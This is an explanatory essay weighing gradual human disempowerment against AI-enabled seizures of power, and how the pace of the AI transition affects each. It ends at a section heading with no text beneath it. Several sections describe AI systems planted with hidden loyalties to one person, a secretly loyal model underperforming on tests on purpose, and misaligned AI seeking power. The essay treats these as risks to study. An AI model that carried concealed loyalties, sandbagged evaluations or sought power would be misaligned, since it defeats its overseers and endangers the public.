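# Gradual disempowerment, power concentration and the choice of pace for the AI transition

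## What are the two risks, and what does it mean to choose a pace?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave most people with much less say over how their societies run. Researchers describe two ways this could happen. People may lose influence gradually as AI takes over their roles in the economy, government and culture, or a company, a government or a single person may deliberately use AI to take control. The speed of AI progress affects both risks, possibly in opposite directions.

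Suppose the AI transition takes thirty years. Dozens of companies sell AI systems of roughly equal quality, and employers replace staff with them because their competitors already have. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI firms instead of taxes on wages, and listen less to voters whose work they no longer need. Elections still take place and nobody seizes power, but by the end hardly any important decision depends on what people want.

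Now suppose the AI transition takes nine months. One company's AI systems become good enough to do the company's research, and they improve so quickly that no rival or government can catch up or even follow what is happening. The handful of people in charge of those systems then use them to overpower the state.

The supposed trade-off is that people may gradually lose influence during a slow transition with many competitors, while a fast transition may let a single actor seize control. If both claims are true, slowing down makes a seizure of control less likely but gradual disempowerment more likely.

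Few authors describe this trade-off. It appears when one combines two claims that come mostly from separate bodies of writing. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind much of the slow story, contrasts that story with an abrupt takeover by AI systems, not with a coup by people. It mentions the worry about a small group of humans gaining power, but mainly to add that power might pass to the AI systems instead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, also contrasts them with accounts in which AI systems rapidly seize control. So neither source can simply be cited in support of the trade-off.

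### The basic terms

The transition starts when AI does a large share of skilled work and ends when AI outperforms humans at nearly all of it. Takeoff is the rise in AI capability during the transition. Pace is how fast the transition happens, measured in calendar time. Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, steering or halting AI development.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any coordinated seizure of power. In the extreme case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, humans can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Power concentration is a state in which one person or a small group holds most political, military or economic power and nobody can remove them. A seizure of power, such as an AI-enabled coup, is an act by which a person or group takes such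 power illegitimately.

Power can become concentrated without any illegitimate act. For example, one firm might gain most of the world's economic power through ordinary sales. Gradual disempowerment need not concentrate power at all, because the influence that humans lose could be spread across many AI systems and the organisations that run them.

The two risks differ in whether somebody takes power on purpose. Despite the word "gradual", neither is defined by its speed. A would-be autocrat can take ten years to weaken the courts and the press, and competition could push people out of decisions within two or three years if AI improved quickly enough. This matters because if gradual disempowerment were slow by definition, the link between slowness and disempowerment would be trivially true.

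A world is unipolar if it has one dominant actor, and multipolar if several actors compete with and check one another. A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next.

### What "slow takeoff" runs together

People use "slow takeoff" to mean at least three things: a late start, a long transition or a smooth one. Any of these can happen without the others. AI might do little skilled work until 2060 and then surpass humans within six months, in which case the transition would start late but be very short. A transition that began in 2027 and lasted twenty years would start early but be slow. A ten-year transition might consist of two sudden jumps with long flat stretches between them, while a six-month one could be smooth. For this reason, the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate factors. It treats the number of powerful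 actors as another factor.

The three can even conflict. If early AI systems are useful, they attract money and speed up research, so smooth progress may reach a given level of capability sooner than a jump after years of little progress.

The distinction also matters for real proposals. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) until 2040. This sets a date for the end of the transition. If AI does a large share of skilled work long before 2040, the delay makes the transition longer. If the same measures also hold back earlier systems, they mostly postpone its start.

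Even writers who measure pace by the length of the transition disagree about what counts as slow. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarized in the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, in an essay for the Global Priorities Project, call a takeoff of years or decades slow and one of months, weeks or days fast. Paul Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, uses economic output instead of a direct measure of intelligence. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

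| Source | What counts as "slow" | What the measure tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, in *Superintelligence 6* | Decades or centuries | Time from human-level AI to radical superintelligence |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Years or decades | Time from near-human AI to AI far beyond humans in almost all areas, or to AI doing almost all productive work |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling before any one-year doubling | World economic output |
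| CeSIA | Months or years | AI capabilities |

Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call a five-year takeoff slow, as would CeSIA, while Bostrom would call it moderate. By Christiano's definition it could be slow or fast, because his test depends on the order of the doublings in output, not on the takeoff's length.

Christiano's "slow" is also very fast by any historical standard. Doubling output in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists the lengths of past doublings of world output: 1,000 years for the one that ended in the year 1000, 200 years for the one that ended in 1765, and 40 years for the one that ended in 1900. The quickest on the list took 15 years and ended in 1975, and the latest had already lasted more than 20, which corresponds to growth below 3.5 percent a year. A slow takeoff would need growth more than five times as fast,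 and a one-year doubling could follow immediately, in which case world output would quadruple in five years. Legislatures and courts would have one or two election cycles to respond.

A sudden takeoff would be even more unusual by a similar measure. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched history for doublings of world output that were not preceded by another doubling over a period about four times as long. A likely case occurred around 9000 BC, when agriculture began, but records from that time are sparse. The centuries after 1300 come close but do not qualify, because output had already doubled in the 1,200 years up to 1200.

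Measuring takeoff by output can make slow progress in AI look fast. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which the AI-driven part starts out tiny but grows faster than the rest. AI could then improve steadily for many years and barely affect world output until just before it became transformative. By Christiano's test, this would count as a fast takeoff. The definition is a rough guide to how soon most people would feel the change, but a less reliable guide to how long developers and governments had to prepare.

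In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that disempowerment is "gradual" only compared with the standard scenario, which is very abrupt, and that it might take only a few years.

### Pace and the number of actors are separate

The two scenarios at the start varied both the pace and the number of actors. All four combinations are possible, and the literature has an example of each.

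*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, describes a fast transition with one dominant actor. Aschenbrenner thinks that growth could reach tens of percent a year, that the leading economies would dwarf the others within a decade at most, and that militaries without superintelligence would be hopelessly outclassed within years. The dominant actor here is a country or an alliance, and who controls it internally is a separate question.

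*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast by Kokotajlo, describes a fast transition with several actors. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary, competition between the United States and China speeds up the path to superintelligence, and the story can end in a takeover by AI systems that nobody controls. A race among several actors may therefore end with a single winner, which may not be human.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* argues that even in a slow transition, a corporation that keeps its discoveries to itself for several years has a reasonable chance of becoming the one dominant actor (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term, which the next part explains). A company that does not sell its innovations forgoes income, and spies, hackers and departing staff may carry them off anyway. But only the company that hoards an innovation can use it, and big firms often hold back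 competitors, for instance by lobbying for rules that make it harder to enter the market.

If there are many actors and the pace is slow, the result is the world Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which firms and governments that keep humans involved lose out to those that do not.

Claims about pace and claims about the number of actors therefore need separate arguments. Evidence that competition erodes human influence is evidence about multipolar worlds, and it takes a further argument to conclude that slowing down is dangerous.

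### Why people expect a slow transition to have many actors

That further argument goes back at least to Bostrom's book. Bostrom models the growth of machine intelligence with a simple relation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom expects AI to attract more investment once it reaches human level. Later it passes a point he calls crossover, after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself and each improvement helps produce the next. If recalcitrance stays flat or falls, growth accelerates. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, though he does not rule out a slow one. The notes in *Superintelligence 6* object that it is far from obvious that one project could come to supply most of its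 own inputs while the rest of the world was improving too.

Bostrom then asks how the speed of takeoff affects power, and Katja Grace (2014) sets out the argument in *Superintelligence 7*. A project gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, if its capability is far enough ahead of everyone else's. A faster takeoff widens that gap. A project with such an advantage may use it to form a singleton, a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

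In the historical cases Bostrom considers, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years. If going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes six weeks, a project with a six-month lead finishes before the runner-up starts. If it takes ten years at a steady rate, the runner-up is never more than a twentieth of the distance behind. But Bostrom adds that if progress accelerates, even a close follower can be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. The example also assumes that the lead stays at six months, which a slow transition does not guarantee.

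In a guest section of Grace's post, Christiano disagreed with Bostrom about how likely a small group is to outcompete the rest of the world. He wrote that new technologies usually spread worldwide, because a small group with an advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined and gains more by selling its technology than by keeping it to itself. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader replied that a smaller jump could be enough, since a project could aim at a narrower target such as the world's armies. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than those armies, and that a firm that grew so rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to conquer anyone.

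Christiano nevertheless agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise. The two writers disagreed widely about how likely such changes are, so their agreement about the result is some evidence for it, although both were reasoning from general considerations and neither could test the claim on AI.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to favour a highly multipolar outcome, because commercial developers would probably license copies of their systems for many uses and competitors would have time to develop comparable systems. They also gave reasons to prefer a slow takeoff that don't depend on the number of actors. Safety researchers would know much better what kind of system they were working on, which could make their work several times more valuable, and public alarm might increase the total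 amount of such work, perhaps hundreds of times over.

They were unsure whether a multipolar outcome would be good overall. It would probably stay closer to the existing balance of power in the short term, and it would be less exposed to the failure or betrayal of any single system. But they recommended pushing towards slow takeoff mainly because of the extra safety work. Gradual disempowerment gives a reason for their doubt. If competition among many actors wears away human influence, the balance of power that they counted as an advantage may last only for a while.

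### Loss of control, and who sets the pace

A third risk also bears on pace. Misaligned AI systems, meaning those whose objectives differ from what people intended, might take power for themselves. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues for this risk from six premises, including that developers will have strong incentives to build capable systems that plan, and that some of these systems will seek power over humans because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith put the chance of such an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent, and a year later raised the estimate to more than 10 percent.

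The usual reason for wanting to go slower is that safety research takes time, even when AI systems do most of it. Carlsmith's essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) starts from this point. But no single actor sets the pace for everyone. A developer with a lead can use it to work on safety only while the lead lasts. Getting more time than that requires several actors to slow down together.

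Carlsmith gives a simple model, with illustrative percentages, of two rival countries choosing whether to rush to build superintelligence. The chance of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you do better to rush too, since you lower the risk and get a world order you prefer. If the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may well not be worth that. The model has two stable outcomes, both countries rushing or both going slowly, and which one they reach depends partly on what each expects the other to do. A government that does not believe in the danger would rush regardless.

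Gradual disempowerment and seizures of power would remain risks even if researchers solved misalignment. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to stop humans from gradually losing influence. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, which is what makes those operators so powerful. The two risks are therefore easiest to compare with misalignment mostly set aside. Misalignment still matters here because it gives the strongest independent reason to slow down, and slowing down may change who holds power. Carlsmith, who broadly favours being able to restrain AI development, thinks it is not obvious whether certain kinds of restraint would raise or lower the risk of concentrated power.

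## Why would a fast transition help one actor seize control?

A fast transition could help an actor seize control by turning a lead of a few months into a large gap in capability, and by leaving courts, legislatures and rivals less time to respond. But better AI brings political power only if it can replace the people whose help a seizure of power normally requires.

### Why rulers need other people

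Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run the ministries, and workers to produce what the state taxes, and any of these people can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research institute Forethought, argues that this need for cooperation spreads power across society even under dictators, and that sufficiently advanced AI would remove that need. Such AI would outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. A ruler with these systems could replace anyone who refused, including the allies who had helped him into power.

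Ordinary military coups show how much seizing power depends on cooperation. In episode 46 of *AXRP*, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they work. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so most of them back whoever they expect to win. The plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. They take over a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, soldiers expect the coup to succeed and go along with it, so a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power.

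Established democracies rarely have such coups, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. Democracies are less safe from an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his own power one at a time. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers regarded it as authoritarian. Such a leader still has to hold a large coalition together and find officials willing to carry out each step. He can go further with fewer supporters if AI does the officials' work. If robots replace soldiers, the army's loyalty depends on whoever trained the robots. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with a tenth of such an army if the rest did nothing during the crisis.

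### Three risk factors, and how far each depends on pace

Forethought describes three developments that would make a coup more likely: AI workforces openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. The pace of the transition matters most for exclusive access.

Open loyalty requires neither secrecy nor a lead. A head of state could demand, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. In one of Forethought's examples, the designers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear rule for when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The army must first have deployed AI on a large scale, and a slow transition leaves plenty of time for that. A fast transition raises the risk mainly because a government that fears a rival may rush to field systems that nobody has checked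 properly. It is therefore unclear whether going faster makes open loyalty more or less dangerous.

The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do the company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on, until systems descended from it controlled weapons. If the company's AI is far better than anything the auditors have, they may well miss the loyalty, and if AI has replaced the company's human researchers, no employee is left to notice it. Slower progress makes exposure more likely. On AXRP, Davidson imagined a company that plants a loyalty in a model and goes undetected for five years, until somebody runs a newly invented test on a stored copy.

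Exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has, can be dangerous even if the army and the civil service use no AI. Forethought expects fewer developers to have the most capable models, and fewer people within each developer to be able to use them. The cost of developing the best models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would leave fewer organisations able to compete. Governments might also merge projects for security, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull far ahead of the others. Within a company, many researchers currently need the strongest models for their work, but once AI does the research, perhaps only the executives will have access. Rising costs and government mergers could concentrate access at any pace, but the argument about AI speeding up research depends on a fast transition.

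The risk factors can also reinforce one another. A company head with exclusive access could use it to plant loyalties that nobody else can detect. A president could ask his AI how to get loyal systems into the army. A loyal system could do its best work only for the person it secretly serves and give everyone else poor advice.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose that a developer's capability doubles every d months, and that its nearest rival follows the same path L months later. Then:

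Leader's advantage = 2^(L/d)

A six-month lead gives a larger advantage when capability grows faster. The leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every 12 months, 4 times if it doubles every 3 months, and 64 times if it doubles every month. At one doubling a year, the leader would need a six-year lead to be 64 times as capable.

This works only if "capability" means something countable, such as how much research a developer's AI can do in a day. Twice as much research does not necessarily bring twice as much power.

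The faster the transition, the shorter the lead an actor would need to seize control. Christiano thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold jump, which is a little more than 13 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take a lead of over 13 years, which is hard to imagine. At one doubling a month, it would take just over 13 months. The leading AI companies are much richer than that team, and by the same reasoning, a company with a hundred times the budget would need a hundredfold jump, or a lead of less than seven months at monthly doublings.

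The formula assumes that the doubling time is constant and that the rival stays exactly L months behind. The second assumption fails if the rival steals the leader's model. A month-old copy would cut the rival's lag from six months to one, and with monthly doublings the leader's advantage would fall from 64-fold to twofold. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model, and it would fall behind again unless it also learned how the leader makes improvements.

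Rivals who imitate the leader's technology take longer to catch up than those who steal it, and the same delay leaves them further behind when progress is faster. Forethought notes that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year, so less wealthy groups could often reproduce the best results one or two years later. A group that is a year behind has half the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than a four-thousandth of it if capability doubles every month.

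A lead can also grow. Suppose two developers each double their capability every three months, and the leader is six months ahead, which makes it four times as capable as its rival. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to speed up research, and its capability starts doubling every month while the rival's still doubles every three. Six months later, the leader is 64 times as capable as the rival. If the rival gets the same speed-up when it reaches the same level, it is still only six months behind. If it does not, perhaps because the leader has bought up the available chips or persuaded the government to restrict competitors, it will need 18 months to reach the leader's current level.

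### Why growth in software would concentrate power most

Whether capability could double every month depends on which inputs have to grow. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three cases: AI improves only AI software, it improves both software and chip design, or it improves both and also expands chip production. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress that comes from AI improving AI software, without more chips.

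A developer could go through a software intelligence explosion in the data centres it already has. It would need no new suppliers or building permits, outsiders would see little of what was happening, and the developer could copy each improvement to all its chips at once. Making more chips takes longer and depends on many firms and governments, often in several countries, to build the plants, supply the machinery and generate the power. Any of them can raise its price, serve a rival or refuse, and competitors can see the factories going up.

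Forethought cites Davidson's estimate of a 40 percent chance that, in the first four months after AI has fully taken over AI research, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. That would be nine times as fast, enough to cut a doubling time of nine months to one month. An actor with a four-month lead would then be as far ahead as ChatGPT was of GPT-2. The estimate is a personal judgement about something nobody has observed, and Davidson thinks it more likely than not that progress would be slower. But it is a reason to take the one-month case in the arithmetic seriously.

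Software is also easier to steal than a chip plant, since a thief can copy a model as a file. Growth that needs factories might still leave one country dominant if it could build them much faster than anyone else, but that would take years, and other countries could see it happening.

### Less time to notice and respond

Even a modest lead could be dangerous if nobody has time to respond. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid AI progress would bring problems much faster than human institutions can handle, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error. For example, a constitutional case that takes two years to reach a supreme court would do little to stop a change that takes nine months.

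A fast transition can also keep opponents from knowing that there is something to oppose, because companies use their models internally for months before releasing them. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June, according to Forethought. A three-month delay hides very little if capability doubles every year, but if it doubled every month, the public would see a model an eighth as capable as the company's newest one. In April 2025 nothing required companies to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could do badly on tests on purpose.

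AI could speed up the defenders as well. Legislators could use it to draft laws, and auditors could use it to search a model for hidden loyalties. But this helps only if their AI is nearly as good as the plotters', which it wouldn't be if the plotters had exclusive access to the best models. Some safeguards also have to be in place early. Forethought thinks that agreements to share power after the transition, for instance, are feasible only if people work on them before progress speeds up. A side that knows it is winning has much less reason to sign one.

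### How large are leads now?

So far, leads have been short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and about mid-2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks. A company's lead can last longer than a single model's, because the company may overtake its own model with a newer one.

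The distance to the followers is larger. Epoch AI compared the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the first months of 2026 the open ones were four months behind on average. Epoch AI also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If those lags stayed the same while progress sped up, the formula would give the following advantages:

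| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (closed over open-weight models) | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 6 months (the example above) | 1.4 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 7 months (United States over China) | 1.5 times | 5 times | 128 times |

The lags are less precise than they look. Epoch AI also put the gap between open and closed models at 8 index points, which is closer to seven months of progress than to four at the recent rate of about 14 points a year. The index covers only published models, so a company could be further ahead internally. Still, these figures don't show a single dominant developer like the one in the coup scenarios, and the frequent changes in the lead are some evidence that rivals can catch up at the present pace.

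However, developers have begun to restrict their most dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes how the partners in Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find and fix software bugs before public release. Forethought recommends something close to this, that developers should give hacking capabilities first to the people who protect critical systems and only later to everyone else. A group of partners is much safer than one person with sole access. But the arrangement creates a period in which a company and those it selects can do things that others can't, and a few months of privileged access give them a larger advantage when capabilities grow faster.

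The index gives little sign that AI research has started to accelerate itself. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed in 2024, from about 8 points a year before April to about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Those new methods are a simpler explanation than AI improving itself. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

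A runaway process should eventually bend that line upwards. But the index has no natural unit, so a steady rise in points may correspond to exponential growth in the useful work models can do. AI may also already be contributing a good deal to research that is getting harder, in which case the line could stay straight for a while even as people did less of the work. According to these figures, leads have been short under ordinary progress, but we can't infer from them how long leads would last after AI had taken over the research.

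### From a capability lead to political control

Better AI does not automatically give its owner military power, partly because physical work takes time. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that new technologies require experiments, and that intelligence helps to choose an experiment but doesn't make it run faster. Luuk writes about AI agents acting for themselves, but the same delay would hold up a person who wanted to use AI to invent weapons.

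In Luuk's model, an agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a share r of hypotheses are productive. Its chance of a useful pick is therefore β + (1 − β)r. The advantage of a smart agent over an ordinary one is:

Speed-up = [β(smart) + (1 − β(smart))r] / [β(ordinary) + (1 − β(ordinary))r]

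Even if productive hypotheses are extremely rare, the smart agent's speed advantage over the ordinary one cannot exceed β(smart) divided by β(ordinary). With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the smart agent is at most nine times as fast. In Luuk's simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast. Slower tests delayed every agent. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

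The ceiling of nine assumes that intelligence means choosing the next test well. The formula doesn't cover a developer that runs thousands of tests at once or finds a quicker way of testing. The argument about delay is stronger, since prototypes need trials and factories need building whoever designs them. But Luuk also finds that physical delays give the least protection where everything is digital, and doesn't deny that a clever system could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. A plotter who can hack an existing automated army avoids the delay of building one. Requiring approval at critical points could slow him down. In the digital simulations, ten such checkpoints cut the smart agent's advantage from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

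A fast transition widens the leader's advantage, but it also leaves fewer machines for the leader to take over, because armies and ministries adopt new technology slowly. Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI: giving one person command of it, planting hidden loyalties in it, hacking it, or secretly building a new force. Only the last would work if the state's own army had not yet deployed such systems. In a nine-month transition, most soldiers, civil servants and power-station engineers would probably still be human at the end. A transition of several years, with a moderate lead and an army full of robots, might therefore be more dangerous in this respect than a very short one with an enormous lead. Forethought expects military competition to speed up adoption, which would weaken this point but not remove it.

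Davidson accepts part of the objection. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him whether a president could carry out a coup with exclusive access alone, and Davidson called this "a lot less clear" than a coup with openly loyal military AI. He thought the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to ask for advice on getting loyal systems into the army. Without those systems, the president would have to produce powerful weapons in a few automated factories, which assumes a great deal about what superintelligence could do with little physical equipment. So exclusive access, which depends most on pace, may not be enough for a coup, while openly loyal robots could be enough without any lead. This weakens the link between speed and coups, but a lead could still help someone get loyal robots deployed.

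A lead in AI could also help in ordinary politics, without any robots. Someone with much better AI than his opponents could use it to plan campaigns, write propaganda and find gaps in the constitution. It is uncertain how much this would help. On AXRP, Davidson mentioned two studies in which AI was almost as persuasive as the most persuasive humans. But he expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding and mathematics, because training gives it little feedback on whether a political plan would have worked.

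The obstacles also differ between companies and governments. A company's executives would have exclusive access to its AI from the start, whereas a president would have to take that access from them. But the executives would have to hide any loyalty they planted in the army's systems. Davidson pointed out that the army would use hundreds of different programs and machines, inspected by people who already worry about foreign spies. A president, however, can openly demand obedient robots and claim a legal right to them. Davidson knew of no arms manufacturer that had staged a coup with its own weapons. He thought this was partly because weapons need soldiers to use them, and partly because several suppliers would have to conspire. Robots would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI supplier would not need to conspire with others.

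People can also resist after a coup. Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where a military government returned the country to more democratic rule because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. Sufficiently capable AI could replace people who went on strike, but only after somebody had installed it in their workplaces. A usurper who seized power early in a fast transition would need human workers to keep the country running until then. Governments might also confiscate a company's assets before it became too strong, as Christiano expected. That would stop the company but give its AI to the government, whose leader might have similar ambitions.

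### Anyone who seizes power through AI has to trust it

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI depends on the AI instead. Human helpers may change sides, but misaligned AI systems may never have been loyal to him at all. Davidson said on AXRP that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be unwise to put it in charge of a robot army. If he wrongly believed it was loyal, the coup could still succeed, but the AI might later remove him.

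Filan hoped that the risk of misalignment would deter the heads of AI companies from planting hidden loyalties. Anyone who plants one has shown that an AI system can conceal its aims, and it might be concealing them from him too. Filan asked whether people with comfortable lives would accept even a one-in-twenty chance of that. Davidson doubted that this would deter them, because a company could train a model to pass outsiders' tests and keep better tests for itself that the model had never learned to cheat. He also expected that companies would be able to plant hidden loyalties before AI could work out such a deception on its own. And he thought executives who had already decided to sell the model widely would have accepted much of the risk anyway. He agreed, though, that a plotter would need to get his AI into the army faster than other companies got theirs in, and that someone who took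 misalignment seriously would hesitate to do this.

The pace of the transition affects how much anyone can learn about AI systems before relying on them to seize power. Over ten years, a would-be ruler could test successive systems and watch how they behaved in less important jobs. If the transition took nine months, he would have to hand over the army to systems only a few weeks old. Cautious people might decide against it, unless they feared someone else was about to do it. A seizure of power in a very fast transition would therefore be more likely to come from someone reckless or frightened, and more likely to end with the AI in charge.

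## How could human influence drain away without anyone seizing it?

Would-be dictators are limited by their need for other people's help, and the same kind of need protects people when nobody is planning a coup. Companies pay workers because they need their labour, and governments have built schools partly because they needed educated workers. If AI did the work, companies and governments could neglect people without losing much, and might do so without anyone planning it. This change is the basis of Kulveit and colleagues' argument that humanity could be gradually disempowered.

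### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People keep them that way partly by deliberate action, such as voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought for nearly everything they do, so a state that starves its people eventually runs out of workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate action. It is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

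As AI made employers and governments less reliant on people, strikes, boycotts and votes would also lose force. A strike does little harm to an employer who can give the strikers' work to AI, and neither does a boycott by people who have hardly any money to spend. People could still vote, but a government that no longer needed their labour, taxes or military service would lose less by ignoring them between elections, or by making elections matter less.

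The argument depends on AI being able to replace people at nearly everything. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, and people moved on to work the machines couldn't do. Somebody still had to decide what to type into a calculator, but AI can increasingly make those decisions too. The argument would be much weaker if some essential work remained that only humans could do, because they could threaten to stop doing it.

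### The economy: people lose the wages that companies compete for

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US output, and about 60 percent of output goes to workers, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Companies sell coffee because people can pay for it, and people can pay mainly because they work. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and companies have less reason to make what people want. More of the economy then goes into what AI systems and their operators need, such as data centres.

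People could lose influence while getting richer. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people still have a good income, perhaps from shares or government payments, but control a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

People might get no warning from their wages. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI takes over tasks until none are left for humans, and wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. People's expectations could also speed up the shift to AI. If students and firms expect AI to take over translation, students have little reason to study it and firms have little reason to train them, so fewer people could compete with AI when it arrived.

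### Culture: ideas no longer need people to spread

Until now, ideas have needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to disappear with them, which limits how much harm it can do. If AI systems write, select and distribute most of what people read, and read much of it themselves, an idea could spread widely even while destroying the people who believe it.

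Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 sometimes behaved like a moody and occasionally hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then make unrelated models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, behave like Sydney. The harm was slight, and people did much of the spreading because they found Sydney entertaining. The example therefore shows that a pattern can pass from model to model through public text, but not that culture can develop without people.

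Human culture might also flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences than before, but which have little influence within the modern states around them.

### The state: governments can enforce and write laws without people

Police officers and soldiers come from the population they control, so a government that treats people too badly risks a mutiny. AI that did the surveillance and policing would remove this risk, even if nobody planned a dictatorship. A city might buy such systems only to reduce crime, but the same systems could predict a protest and stop it before it began.

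Elected politicians could lose influence too. Kulveit and colleagues imagine ministers who ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. The ministers would still sign every bill. But if the legal system became too complicated for humans to follow, neither ministers nor voters could judge the advice without asking another AI.

### How a remedy for one loss can cause another

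Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution moves the loss of human influence from the economy to the state, which is under similar pressure. This may limit how well the economy, culture and the state can correct one another. If people lost their wages, for example, voters could ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. That would replace the money, but it would also weaken the government's reason to invest in its citizens. A government that relies on income tax loses revenue when people can't work, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them productive. It would have much less reason to do so if its revenue came from AI profits. Citizens would also depend on the government for their income, which would give it power over them.

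They cite states that live on oil revenue as an example. These governments need little tax revenue, which makes citizens less involved in politics, and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is. Democracies that start taxing AI profits while their institutions are strong might do as well, though Norway's government still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

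Companies that pay most of a country's taxes could demand favourable laws. Companies with large investments in advanced AI already own most of the biggest social media sites, so they could also influence what voters think of those laws. If the government regulated the sites to protect voters, it would gain more power over what people read. None of this has to go badly, since a government can also use its power over companies to protect people. But Kulveit and colleagues expect it to, because they think companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to hand more over to AI.

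### Competition punishes those who keep humans in charge

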